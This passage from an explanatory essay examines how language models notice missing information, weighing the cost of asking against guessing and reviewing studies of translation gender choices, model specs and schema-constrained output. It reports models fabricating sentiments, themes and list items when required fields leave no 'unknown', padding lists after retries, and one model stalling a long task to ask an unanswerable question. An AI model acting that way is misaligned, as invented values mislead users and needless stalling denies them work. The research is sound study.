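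Current models rarely point out missing information unless they are told to look for it. In tests reported in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models tried to answer ambiguous queries immediately and often made the wrong assumption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or the place from research questions, then gave the questions to three AI agents that search the literature and write reports. Each agent most often wrote a report with no sign that it had noticed the omission. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on.

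The reports met the users' original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A user would see a properly referenced answer to a slightly different question, much as an employer sees a fluent sentence with *trabajador*.

A model may also detect a gap without mentioning it. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test using ambiguous financial questions, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of open models could identify the type of ambiguity in a question. The researchers caution that the signal may partly reflect differences in input length and wording. Even if it does reflect ambiguity, that wouldn't show that the model uses the information when it writes its answer.

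### Measuring uncertainty in translation

Another way to test whether a model detects missing information is to sample many translations of the same sentence and see how much they vary. A model should be sure of a person's gender when the source gives it and unsure when the source leaves it open.

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested this with WinoMT sentences in three versions, such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "he" or "they". They drew 128 translations of each version and measured the spread with entropy, as Intent-Sim does. For gender alone, it runs from 0 (all the same) to 1 (an even split). For this sentence, the Spanish version of a translation system called OPUS-MT produced the following:

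| Pronoun in the English | Feminine translations of "mechanic" | Gender entropy | Ideal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| she | 43 of 128 | 0.92 | 0 |
| they | 0 of 128 | 0 | 1 |

The system was undecided when the sentence gave the answer with "she" and certain when "they" left it open. The stereotype that mechanics are men can explain both results, because only "she" conflicts with it.

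To compare whole systems, the researchers calculate the relative entropy

Δ*H* = (*H*(given) − *H*(open)) / ½(*H*(given) + *H*(open))

where *H*(given) is the entropy when the pronoun gives the gender and *H*(open) is the entropy when it doesn't. A well-behaved system has a negative score, because it varies more when the gender is open. For the main results, the researchers based *H* on how similar the sampled translations were in meaning. A count of masculine and feminine nouns would miss gender that appears elsewhere, for instance in a Russian verb.

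The researchers wanted negative scores, which all the Ukrainian systems and two of the three Russian ones had. All the Spanish and French systems had positive scores, from 0.08 to 0.20, although they were the most accurate translators in the study. A system can therefore be good at translation, and even at using "he" and "she", without being unsure when it should be.

Reducing gender bias doesn't guarantee that a model can tell when information is missing, either. After the researchers applied a correction to the Ukrainian system, it made the mechanic feminine in all 128 translations of the "she" version, up from 72. But it also made the mechanic feminine every time in the "they" version, where it had previously used only the masculine.

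These were dedicated translation systems, but *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports related results for general language models. On yes-or-no questions about whether a Chinese sentence was ambiguous, most models did little better than chance. But across 50 sampled English translations of each sentence, every model's translations varied more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, so they reflected some ambiguity that the yes-or-no answers missed.

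Instruction tuning made this difference much smaller. One Chinese phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B gave the first meaning in 40% of its translations and the second in 42%. Afterwards, it gave the first every time. In one of the two datasets, the signal was weakest for incomplete sentences, the type closest to "I hired a worker".

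A model's answers also vary when it doesn't know the facts, so variation can cause false alarms. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), models that see their own conflicting answers sometimes invent an ambiguity to explain them. The user then has to answer a question about a distinction that doesn't exist.

### Readings within a model's reach

Whether a model can detect that information is missing also depends on what it has learned. Tang and colleagues use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", whose answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the number of correct answers the question's world ambiguity, which here is at least two. Its model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can give. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of one, so it has no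 second answer to prompt a clarifying question.

Their method for estimating model ambiguity works as follows:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers six times, and the software combines the lists.
2. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"
3. The model answers each new question ten times. An answer stays on the list if it is the most frequent reply and comes back at least six times.

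If no possible answers remain, the model should admit that it doesn't know. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if two or more remain, it should ask for clarification.

The third step removes many of the answers that smaller models make up. On 100 questions with carefully checked labels, GPT-5.4 mini scored 74.1 out of 100 for finding the answers within its reach, compared with 59.4 when it listed answers once. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same both ways (68.9 and 68.5).

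GPT-5.5 also did well on 100 questions with only one correct answer. When asked once for a list of answers, it gave only the correct one 84% of the time, so it added a false alternative in at most 16% of cases. Newer models may therefore raise fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 did, although listing answers is a different task from judging ambiguity.

Model ambiguity can explain why a model fails to ask, but it's a poor measure of how well the model serves its user. "Scarlett Johansson" is the wrong answer for someone who meant the 1967 film, whether or not the model knew about that film. Model ambiguity also can't explain the failure with the hired worker, because any model that writes good Spanish knows both *trabajador* and *trabajadora*.

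### Noticing or acting

*Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (Miao, Zhu and Jiang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on forced choices. Five open models translated short English customer messages into languages that require details English can leave out. For example, "I was exhausted" needs *agotado* or *agotada* in Spanish, depending on the speaker's gender, and "my brother" needs the word for either an older or a younger brother in Mandarin. The models had instructions not to assume details the message didn't state. When the message left the detail out, they still chose a single form in 74% of the gender cases and 78% of the sibling cases.

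The same models nearly always recognised that a detail was missing when they were asked about it. They saw the original message and had to choose between the two forms and "not stated". They identified 90% of the details that the messages stated, and the published figures imply that they asserted an unsupported detail in under 1% of the other messages.

The question made the task easier by naming the detail to look for. In the translation task nobody mentioned gender, and the models usually wrote one form without indicating that gender was unspecified. Some models did much better when given a written rule, with six examples, to check whether the message stated the gender and to write a paired form such as *agotado/a* if it didn't. The rate of single forms in messages that didn't state gender fell from 58.7% to 4.3% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 45.3% to 8.0% for Gemma 4 31B. The smallest model,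 Qwen3.5 4B, hardly improved.

The rule also caused false alarms. When a message did state the detail, the models still failed to use just one form about a quarter of the time with the examples and nearly half the time without them.

For gender and similar grammatical choices, the main obstacle is getting models to act when information is missing. Capable models can tell that it is missing, but they need a prompt to check, and checking is sometimes not enough. In the mGeNTE test, models often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then wrote a gendered translation. Mo and colleagues found a related failure in Qwen3 32B, which sometimes described both readings of a phrase, dismissed one as less natural and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous.

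Noticing a gap is the bigger obstacle when nobody can say in advance what might be missing, as with the research questions that Wen and colleagues shortened. It is easier in translation because the choices a language requires are known, so a developer can list them and have the model look for evidence before making each one.

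## When a question is worth more than a guess

A model that notices that "I hired a worker" leaves out the worker's sex still has to choose between guessing and asking the employer. A guess is sometimes wrong, but a question always takes up somebody's time. One way to choose is to estimate how much harm each option would do on average over many similar cases, counting lost time as harm, and pick the option that does less.

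### The basic calculation

Suppose the missing detail has two possible readings and the likelier one has probability *p*. A model that goes with the likelier reading is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so if an error costs *E*,

expected cost of a guess = (1 − *p*) × *E*

A question costs a fixed amount *Q*. For now, assume that the user always knows the answer.

Suppose a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10 points and asking a question carries a penalty of 2. If 70% of the workers in a trade are men, guessing that a particular worker is a man loses 3 points on average, so the model should ask. If 90% are men, the guess loses only 1 point on average, so the model should guess. The two options are equal when the probability *p* that the guess is right is 0.8. In general, they are equal when *p* = 1 − *Q*/*E*, where *Q* is the penalty for asking and *E* is the penalty for a wrong guess.

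Only the ratio of the two penalties affects the decision, so their units don't matter. If the employer needs 5 seconds to answer, these figures make an error equivalent to 25 seconds of trouble. That is plausible for a business email in which somebody has to change two words, but far too low for evidence in court. The table keeps the penalty for asking at 2 and uses invented penalties for an error to show how the point at which asking becomes better than guessing changes.

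| Text | Cost of an error | Ask if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Message to a friend | 3 | (never ask) |
| Business email | 10 | 0.8 |
| Job reference | 50 | 0.96 |
| Witness statement | 1,000 | 0.998 |

The model should never ask about the message to a friend. The likelier of two readings has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected loss from guessing it is at most half the loss from an error, or 1.5 here. At the other extreme, the court interpreters' rule "do not guess" applies whatever the probabilities are, and the last row shows how little this adds to the expected loss.

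Now add neutral wording. Suppose that losing the word for "worker" in *Contraté a una persona* costs 1.5.

| *p* | Guess | Neutral wording | Question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | Neutral wording |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Neutral wording |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Neutral wording |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Guess |

Neutral wording is the best choice up to *p* = 0.85, and guessing is best above that. Asking is never best, because asking and neutral wording each carry a fixed penalty and the one for neutral wording is smaller. Asking can become the best choice when the penalty for neutral wording is greater than 2, for example because the reader needs to know what the person was hired to do, or when no neutral phrase exists, as with French *tu* and *vous*.

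Stating the assumption is often better still. Suppose reading the note adds a loss of 0.5 and correcting a wrong assumption adds 2, since the employer only has to swap two words. At *p* = 0.7 the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1, lower than for any of the other three options. Guessing without a note is better only above about *p* = 0.94. But if the note doesn't reach someone who can correct the mistake in time, an error again adds 10, and the expected loss at *p* = 0.7 is 3.5, which is worse than guessing without a note.

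### Users who don't know the answer

An employer can say whether the worker is a man or a woman, but a tenant asked about the landlord's plumber may have no idea. Let *k* be the probability that the user knows. If the user doesn't, the model has to guess after all and the time spent on the question is lost:

expected cost of asking = *Q* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *p*)*E*

If *p* = 0.7 and the user knows the answer half the time (*k* = 0.5), the expected loss is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for asking and 3 for guessing. Asking is better only if the user knows the answer more than two thirds of the time. If *k* is below 0.4, guessing is better at every *p*, even when the two readings are equally likely.

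Users may also reply without knowing the answer, and a model that trusts the reply will repeat their mistake. If replies are right with probability *r*, the expected loss from asking is 2 + (1 − *r*) × 10. At *p* = 0.7, asking is better than guessing only if more than 90% of replies are right. An employer who doesn't know Spanish might well be right less often than that if the model asks about the noun instead of the worker.

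Willison (2026) quotes a complaint of this kind about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Theo Browne, who tested the model before its release, asked it to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours into the job, it stopped to ask which of two file names one of its own subagents used for video clips. Browne could not have known, so the question could not help, and it held up the work. This is one tester's anecdote, but it shows why a fixed *Q* is too simple for long tasks, where a question that takes 5 seconds to answer can delay the work by hours if the user has gone to lunch.

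### One answer, forty choices

A ten-page employment contract might mention the worker in forty places where Spanish needs a gender. If each error does 10 units of harm, a guess with probability *p* of being right does 40 × (1 − *p*) × 10 units on average, which is 120 at *p* = 0.7 and 40 at *p* = 0.9. One question settles all forty places and does 2 units of harm, so guessing is now better only if *p* is above 0.995.

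Multiplying by forty probably exaggerates the harm. A reader who assumes from the first page that the worker is a man isn't misled further by the masculine adjectives on the second, though whoever corrects the contract has to change every one of them. If the first error counts as 10 units of harm and each later one as 1, a wrong guess does 49 units in total, and the model should switch between asking and guessing at about *p* = 0.96, which is still much higher than the threshold for a single sentence.

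Asking becomes better than neutral wording even sooner, because the neutral phrase adds a penalty each time it appears. Two uses already carry a larger penalty than a question, and forty add up to 60. So even if a model is right to avoid indicating the worker's sex in a one-line message, it may do better to ask about it in a contract. The exception is neutral wording that carries no penalty, such as the Italian *felice*.

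### The value of information

In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information is how much an answer that is certain to be correct would reduce the expected loss from the best available output. A question is worth asking only if asking it adds less loss than that. For the hired worker at *p* = 0.7, the value is 3 − 0 = 3 if the model can otherwise only guess. If the model can also use neutral wording, with a loss of 1.5, the value falls to 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

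An answer is worthless if it can't change the output. The employer could easily say whether the worker is over forty, but the Spanish sentence would be the same either way. The calculation can also give different results for gaps that look alike. Suppose an email leaves open both the worker's sex (*p* = 0.7, harm from an error = 10) and how formally to address the recipient (*p* = 0.95, harm from an error = 6). An answer to the first question is worth 3 and an answer to the second is worth 0.3, so if the burden of asking is 2, the model should ask the first question and guess the answer to the second.

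Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used this idea to rank clarifying questions. Their material came from three technical help forums on StackExchange, where volunteers often need more details before they can solve somebody's problem. They collected about 77,000 posts, each with a clarifying question that someone had asked and the answer to it. They then built a neural network that favours the questions whose expected answers would be most useful. In outline, the score of a question is

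Σ *P*(*a*) × *U*(*a*)

where *P*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* and *U*(*a*) is how useful the post would be with that answer added. On 500 examples that experts had also judged, the network did significantly better than the systems Rao and Daumé compared it with.

Ranking the possible questions identifies the best one, but to decide whether to ask it, the model also needs to consider how much asking would burden the user. Intent-Sim uses entropy to decide when to ask, but entropy measures only how uncertain the answer is, not how much a wrong guess would matter. A 70/30 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.88 bits whether the model is writing a message to a friend or a witness statement, although it should guess in the first case and ask in the second.

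Both approaches depend on the model's ability to detect gaps. In the example of 1,000 requests based on GPT-4.1's record, the model detected about 76 real gaps and raised about 466 false alarms. With *p* = 0.7 and the usual penalties, asking reduces the total penalty by 1 for each real gap, or 76 in all, but each needless question adds 2, or 932 in all. Such a model would do better never to ask unless the penalty for an error were about 48, or 24 times the penalty for a question.

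The estimate of *p* can be just as far off. When the English sentence about the mechanic used "they", the translation system that Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled used the masculine in all 128 Spanish translations. A model that treated that frequency as a probability would estimate *p* = 1 and have no reason to ask.

### What errors cost

The figures so far are invented. Real ones are scarce, but Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured part of the harm a wrong gender causes. They had about 90 people correct the gender in machine translations. Correcting translations into the feminine took significantly more time and editing than correcting them into the masculine, and would also cost more money. The result held across several datasets, languages and types of users.

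The masculine default probably explains most of the difference. A translation that already uses masculine forms needs little or no correction if it is about a man, while one about a woman needs changes to nouns, articles and adjectives. A woman who has her own letter translated therefore gets worse service for the same price. Savoldi and colleagues also found that existing measures of gender bias failed to reflect these differences in effort, so developers can't use a benchmark score to work out how much work an error creates.

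The experiment concerns errors that somebody corrects. Its participants knew they had to check gender, whereas an employer who can't read Spanish will send *un trabajador* as it stands. The harm then depends on what the recipient does with it. A friend may be briefly surprised to meet a woman, but an official comparing a translated statement with an earlier interview could take the mismatched gender for a contradiction in the applicant's story. The choice between singular and plural can matter as much. If a doctor's instructions are in a language without grammatical number and don't give the dose, an English version has to tell the patient to take either "the tablet" or "the tablets". If the harm of an error is set at 1,000, even a guess that is right 99% of the time has an expected harm of 10, five times the burden of a question.

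The burden of asking is also hard to measure, and it may grow with each question. In the image experiment by M R and colleagues, participants on average stopped well short of the 15 questions allowed per picture. They may have lost patience or expected little from further questions. Someone who wants to send an email before a meeting will probably stop sooner than these participants, who had signed up for a study.

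### Who pays

In all these sums, *E* is a single number, but the employer bears only part of it. The worker may bear the rest, for example if she arrives to find paperwork made out for a man. Suppose an error does 4 units of harm to the employer and 6 to the worker. At *p* = 0.7, a guess does the employer 1.2 units of harm on average, which is less than the burden of 2 from answering a question, so the employer would prefer the guess. But the average harm to both people together is 3, so the question is worth asking.

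The employer can complain about a tiresome question, give the reply a bad rating or switch to another service, but the worker harmed by a wrong guess usually doesn't know that a model was involved. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings will therefore collect good evidence about how much questions bother users and hardly any about the harm that errors do to other people. The model will then ask too few questions, even if the training works perfectly.

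Averages also leave out how unevenly the errors fall. The example of the 1,000 workers has this problem in any trade where one sex is the majority. Take 100 employers and *p* = 0.9. If the model always guesses, ten workers, all from the minority sex, suffer a harm of 10 each, for a total of 100. If it always asks, every employer suffers a harm of 2, for a total of 200. Guessing therefore does less total harm. Someone who thinks that harm concentrated on a few people is worse than the same harm spread thinly could still favour asking, but would have to count each error more than double.

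### OpenAI's rules

Developers make this trade-off for millions of users at once, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish their guidance for models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", which is the basic calculation without the numbers. A model should first try to fill the gap from the context or from sources such as files and web pages. It should then usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. For trivial points, OpenAI suggests stating an assumption that the user can correct, which came out best in the calculation above.

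Several of the Spec's examples fit the calculation well:

| Request | Response OpenAI wants | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others | One reading is much likelier, and the user can easily correct it |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless the model remembers that the user follows one of them | No reading is clearly likeliest |
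| What a pill in a blurry photo is for | Ask for the name of the medication | A wrong guess could be dangerous |
| Questions to ask "my nurse" | Write "your nurse", not "her" | Neutral wording costs nothing |

In the second case, a guess may be no better than a question. A fan who gets the wrong roster will notice immediately, so the penalty for an error might be only 3. But there are three possible teams, in American baseball, American football and Japanese baseball. If they are equally likely, a guess is wrong two thirds of the time, so its expected penalty is 2, the same as for a question. In the last case, "your nurse" is ordinary English and loses no information, so it beats a guess at any *p* below 1. In Spanish, the same advice would need *enfermero*, *enfermera* or a longer phrase about the nursing staff, so avoiding a guess would carry some penalty.

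When software rather than a person will process the output, the Spec tells the model not to ask clarifying questions and to carry on "even if there is some ambiguity". In one example, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript, with nothing else in the output. The right way to read a file depends on where the JavaScript will run, so the model assumes Node.js, a common environment, and notes this in a comment at the top of the code. The comment is valid JavaScript, so it can state the assumption without breaking the required format.

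A Spanish sentence has no such place for a comment. When the developer asks for just the translation, OpenAI wants the model to give it without remarks. It also wants the model to change only the aspects of a text it was asked to change. That is hard to do with "I hired a worker", because *trabajador* may add a sex and *persona* drops the job. Without questions or notes, the model has to choose between a guess and neutral wording, and with the values used here neutral wording is the better choice up to *p* = 0.85. A developer who prefers questions can allow for them, as in another example in the Spec, where the model has a function for asking the user about an ambiguous request.

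OpenAI made the advice on questions a "guideline", the weakest level of instruction in the Spec. Users can override a guideline without saying so, for instance through their earlier behaviour. That makes sense because questions burden some users more than others, but it lets an impatient employer decide a matter that also concerns the worker.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. By his account, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise seek clarification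 as needed or offer safer alternatives. For a single sentence, covering the possibilities would mean giving both *un trabajador* and *una trabajadora*.

Two of the changes affect the quantities in the calculation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. This evidence can raise *p*, though Mowshowitz notes that models should be careful not to overgeneralise from it. A memory that the employer called this worker "she" last week settles the question, but the fact that the last three people hired were men is barely relevant. The other change is the value OpenAI calls care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. If models took this value seriously, *E* would again include the worker's share of the harm.

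Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The criticism matters for forced choices because a model needs guidance near the point where a small change in the stakes reverses the answer, not when *p* is 0.99 and the text is a message to a friend.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured overall compliance with an earlier version at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points, fewer than three per point, so the totals are a weak guide to how a model handles missing information.

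### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, relies less on rules. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer to cultivate judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation. They think rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. That reasoning supports the court interpreter's ban on guessing, but not a fixed policy for messages between friends.

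Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" in favour of care for people's deeper interests and intentions, and this also bears on how Claude should read a request. An employer who asks for a translation presumably wants one that describes the worker correctly, even if the request mentions only Spanish. But Askell and Carlsmith also insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. A model that asked about every small gap could not defend the habit as caution, because the delay is also unhelpful.

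The constitution is more explicit about people outside the conversation. It distinguishes Claude's "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from others whose interests Claude should give weight to. The worker belongs to the second group, so on this view a question can be right even when the employer would have preferred a guess. But only the employer is there to answer it, so the worker still depends on the employer being willing to.

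## Forms with no place for "unknown"

A question needs somebody to answer it, but much of what language models write goes straight into another program. Take the customer who wrote "Order 4471 arrived on Tuesday". A company that processes thousands of such messages overnight wants a short record of each one, and every record has to match a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. The records are usually in JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field with a value. The company's schema might look like this:

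| Field | Permitted values | Required |
|---|---|---|
| order_number | Any text | Yes |
| arrival_day | Any text, or null | Yes |
| sentiment | "positive" or "negative" | Yes |

A record that lacks a required field is invalid. The arrival_day field has an escape value, a permitted value that means the information is missing. In JSON this is usually null, but a designer can also add a word such as "unknown" to a field's list of accepted values. The sentiment field has no escape value, and the customer expressed neither of the two sentiments it accepts.

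### How software enforces a schema

Some developers put the schema in the prompt and check the output afterwards, in which case the model can still break the rules. Constrained decoding removes that possibility. It changes how the software picks each token:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid record and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
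3. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% and picks a token.

Suppose the model reaches the sentiment field and gives 90% probability to words like "none" and "unknown", 6% to "positive" and 4% to "negative". The schema allows only the last two, and rescaling makes them 60% and 40%. Greedy decoding then writes "positive" every time, and the record doesn't show that the model gave 90% to answers the schema forbids.

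OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises developers that they needn't worry about a model "omitting a required key, or hallucinating an invalid enum value" (an enum is a fixed list of permitted values). The promise doesn't cover values that are valid but false. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that even models whose output matched the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, noted that when the feature launched in 2024, developers had to list every field as required. A model could not skip a field it had no information for, so it needed a permitted value that meant "unknown".

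Enforcement can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) examines models that must decide whether to call a tool, including cases where they should not. Constrained decoding made them less accurate in those cases and more likely to call a tool. Its main benefit was that more outputs were readable.

### Fill the form or break it

If every permitted answer is unsupported, a model that can still break the schema has to decide whether it should.

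The case for filling in the form is that the program receiving it can't read an explanation. One malformed record may stop a batch of 10,000, so the company loses the 9,999 good records too. The developer may also have reasons for the design that the model can't see. For example, if the company uses "positive" to mean "no complaint", then it is the right value for order 4471. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives this approach some support, since it instructs models to continue despite some ambiguity when their output goes to software.

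The case for breaking the schema is that somebody will notice an invalid record, whereas a fabrication passes every check. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested models by asking them to list things from a document under a schema that required more items than the document held. To score the results, Barali and Paudel had to choose between the instruction and the schema, and they decided that a correct output lists only what is in the document. They argue that an instruction to list all the requests in an email is about that email, while somebody wrote the schema once for a whole system, before seeing any documents. If the schema took priority, any filler would count as correct, including invented items.

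The argument is persuasive for lists, because a short list is still useful. It is weaker for a single required field, because omitting that field can make the whole record unusable.

### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured what models actually do. The test used 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, parenting and city planning. Each came with the number of likes and replies, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know, in three formats:

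- two to four sentences of prose
- a JSON form with an escape value in every field
- a JSON form with required fields and no escape values, which asked for the overall sentiment, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

Any concrete claim about the replies counted as a fabrication. A program scored the forms, and a language model judged the prose. A second judge from a different model family agreed with the first 93% of the time. The table shows how often each model fabricated, with 40 trials in most cells.

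| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
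| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused all 40) |

GPT-5.5 fabricated once in 40 prose answers, never when the form had escape values, and every time the form had none. In one form it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen. It could evidently tell the replies were missing, so the required fields must have caused the difference.

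The other rows give that conclusion less support. The nine open-weight models (the first nine in the table) already fabricated in 91% of their prose answers on average, so the form without escape values could add at most nine percentage points. Sonnet fabricated slightly less in the forms than in prose. For most of these models, the main problem is that they answer questions about replies they haven't seen, whatever the format.

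Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of the forms that offered an escape value, so Usman's claim that all nine open-weight models ignore such values is too strong. Haiku refused every form that had no escape values, but fabricated in more than half of those that had them. Perhaps a form that can't be filled in honestly draws more attention to the missing evidence, though the experiment didn't test this.

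In these trials, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Usman repeated the test on five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, which made it impossible to refuse in prose. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of cases. Adding escape values to the permitted tokens made no difference. In roughly 200 trials, the models never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they used one 12 times in a field about how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that they avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean not giving an answer. A small model may also find it easier to infer sentiment than controversy from a post's wording.

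Usman built every item with the evidence missing, so the percentages don't show how often fabrication happens in ordinary use. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) gives figures from a deployed travel agent. In 1,275 responses with flight data, the model invented a table from nothing only five times. In all five, the table the user wanted had never reached the model, and the invented one, with flight numbers such as UA123, was valid under the schema.

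### Sentiments and quotes

Usman's other test is close to the case of order 4471. It used 20 support tickets that listed details such as the length of the call and its priority, but said that nobody had transcribed the audio. The form required the customer's sentiment, their main complaints and a quote. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of the prose answers, none of the forms with escape values and all of the forms without them. The result differed by field:

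| Required field | What it accepts | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | One value from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list of text entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Any text | 0 of 20 |

In a text field, a model can say that information is missing, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote "no quote available". A fixed list with no "unknown" option doesn't allow this. In a typical case, GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from a customer who had been in touch three times before.

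The record presents the guess as something the customer expressed, so a manager who counts frustrated customers can't separate the guesses from the real complaints. This is a problem even though the inference may be reasonable, since customers who have to call repeatedly often are frustrated, just as most nurses are women.

None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format, although Sonnet had done so in 90% of the forms about social media. Usman suggests that models may be trained to treat inventing one person's words as worse than inventing a summary of what a crowd said. The demand for an exact quote may also have made the problem more obvious. A model that doesn't fabricate on one form may still do so on another. All four models filled in every field correctly when the ticket included the transcript, so caution alone doesn't explain the refusals.

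### The price of refusing

Haiku and Opus mostly refused the social media forms by writing a prose explanation where the program needed JSON, which has the same effect on the program as a crash. Of the combinations Usman tested, only GPT-5.5 with escape values in the form produced neither fabrications nor broken output.

Developers have to prepare for invalid output anyway unless they enforce the schema. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models a financial schema with 369 fields, and none produced a valid record. A well-built system can therefore set aside a record it can't read and continue with the next, so a refusal loses only that record rather than the whole batch.

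Many systems, however, send the error message back to the model and ask again, which can turn an honest answer into a fabricated one. Barali and Paudel tested this with lists that were too short for the schema. In every run, the models added false items far more often after the error message. For Qwen3.5 9B, the share of padded lists rose from 10% to 69%.

A middle option is to refuse in a form that software can read. With the support tickets, Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The output still broke the schema, but a program could detect the refusal and a person could read the reason for it. Usman calls this structured refusal and recommends it as a target for training.

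A developer can also build the refusal into the schema. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, one reply to a complaint about invented values recommends letting the model choose between the normal record and a second layout called something like "insufficient_info". This works even with constrained decoding, because both layouts are valid. OpenAI's interface has had a separate "refusal" value since 2024 (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*), but it is for requests the model declines on safety grounds. With a similar built-in signal for missing information, developers wouldn't have to add one to every schema.

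### Fields that nobody has to fill

Required fields are not the only cause of invented values. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that search commercial databases. To search, an agent fills in parameters, which work like form fields. One search tool had twenty parameters, and each task needed three. Some of the others were impossible to guess, such as the code a server issues to mark the next page of results.

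Two of the models filled in a parameter of this kind in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), and five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every visible parameter. The problem disappeared when the models were given only the three relevant parameters. The models differ as sharply here as in PhantomFill, which suggests that some of them treat any visible field as required.

Li and colleagues also found a milder version of the forced choice. The description of one car-search parameter listed only "used or new", although the database also accepted a value for certified cars. When a user wanted a certified pre-owned car, the models wrote "used" in all 23 cases, and the search returned the wrong kind of car without an error message. Adding the full list of values to the schema solved the problem, so a fixed list is harmful only when the right answer isn't on it.

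### When instructions work

To stop models from guessing, Usman tried an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and required the model to say when it had no data on the reaction. In an earlier version of the task with prose output, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it changed nothing for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without it. Phi-4 always fabricated without the instruction and never did with it, because it wrote null in every field. Each model had only ten trials.

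Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, got a very different result in genetic engineering. They asked each of three models to plan 40 genome insertions or edits. Each plan required six values that the models could not know without specialised software, such as the number of places where the edit might go wrong. That makes 240 values per model. The table shows how many the models invented under two prompts.

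| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 97.1% | 2.1% |

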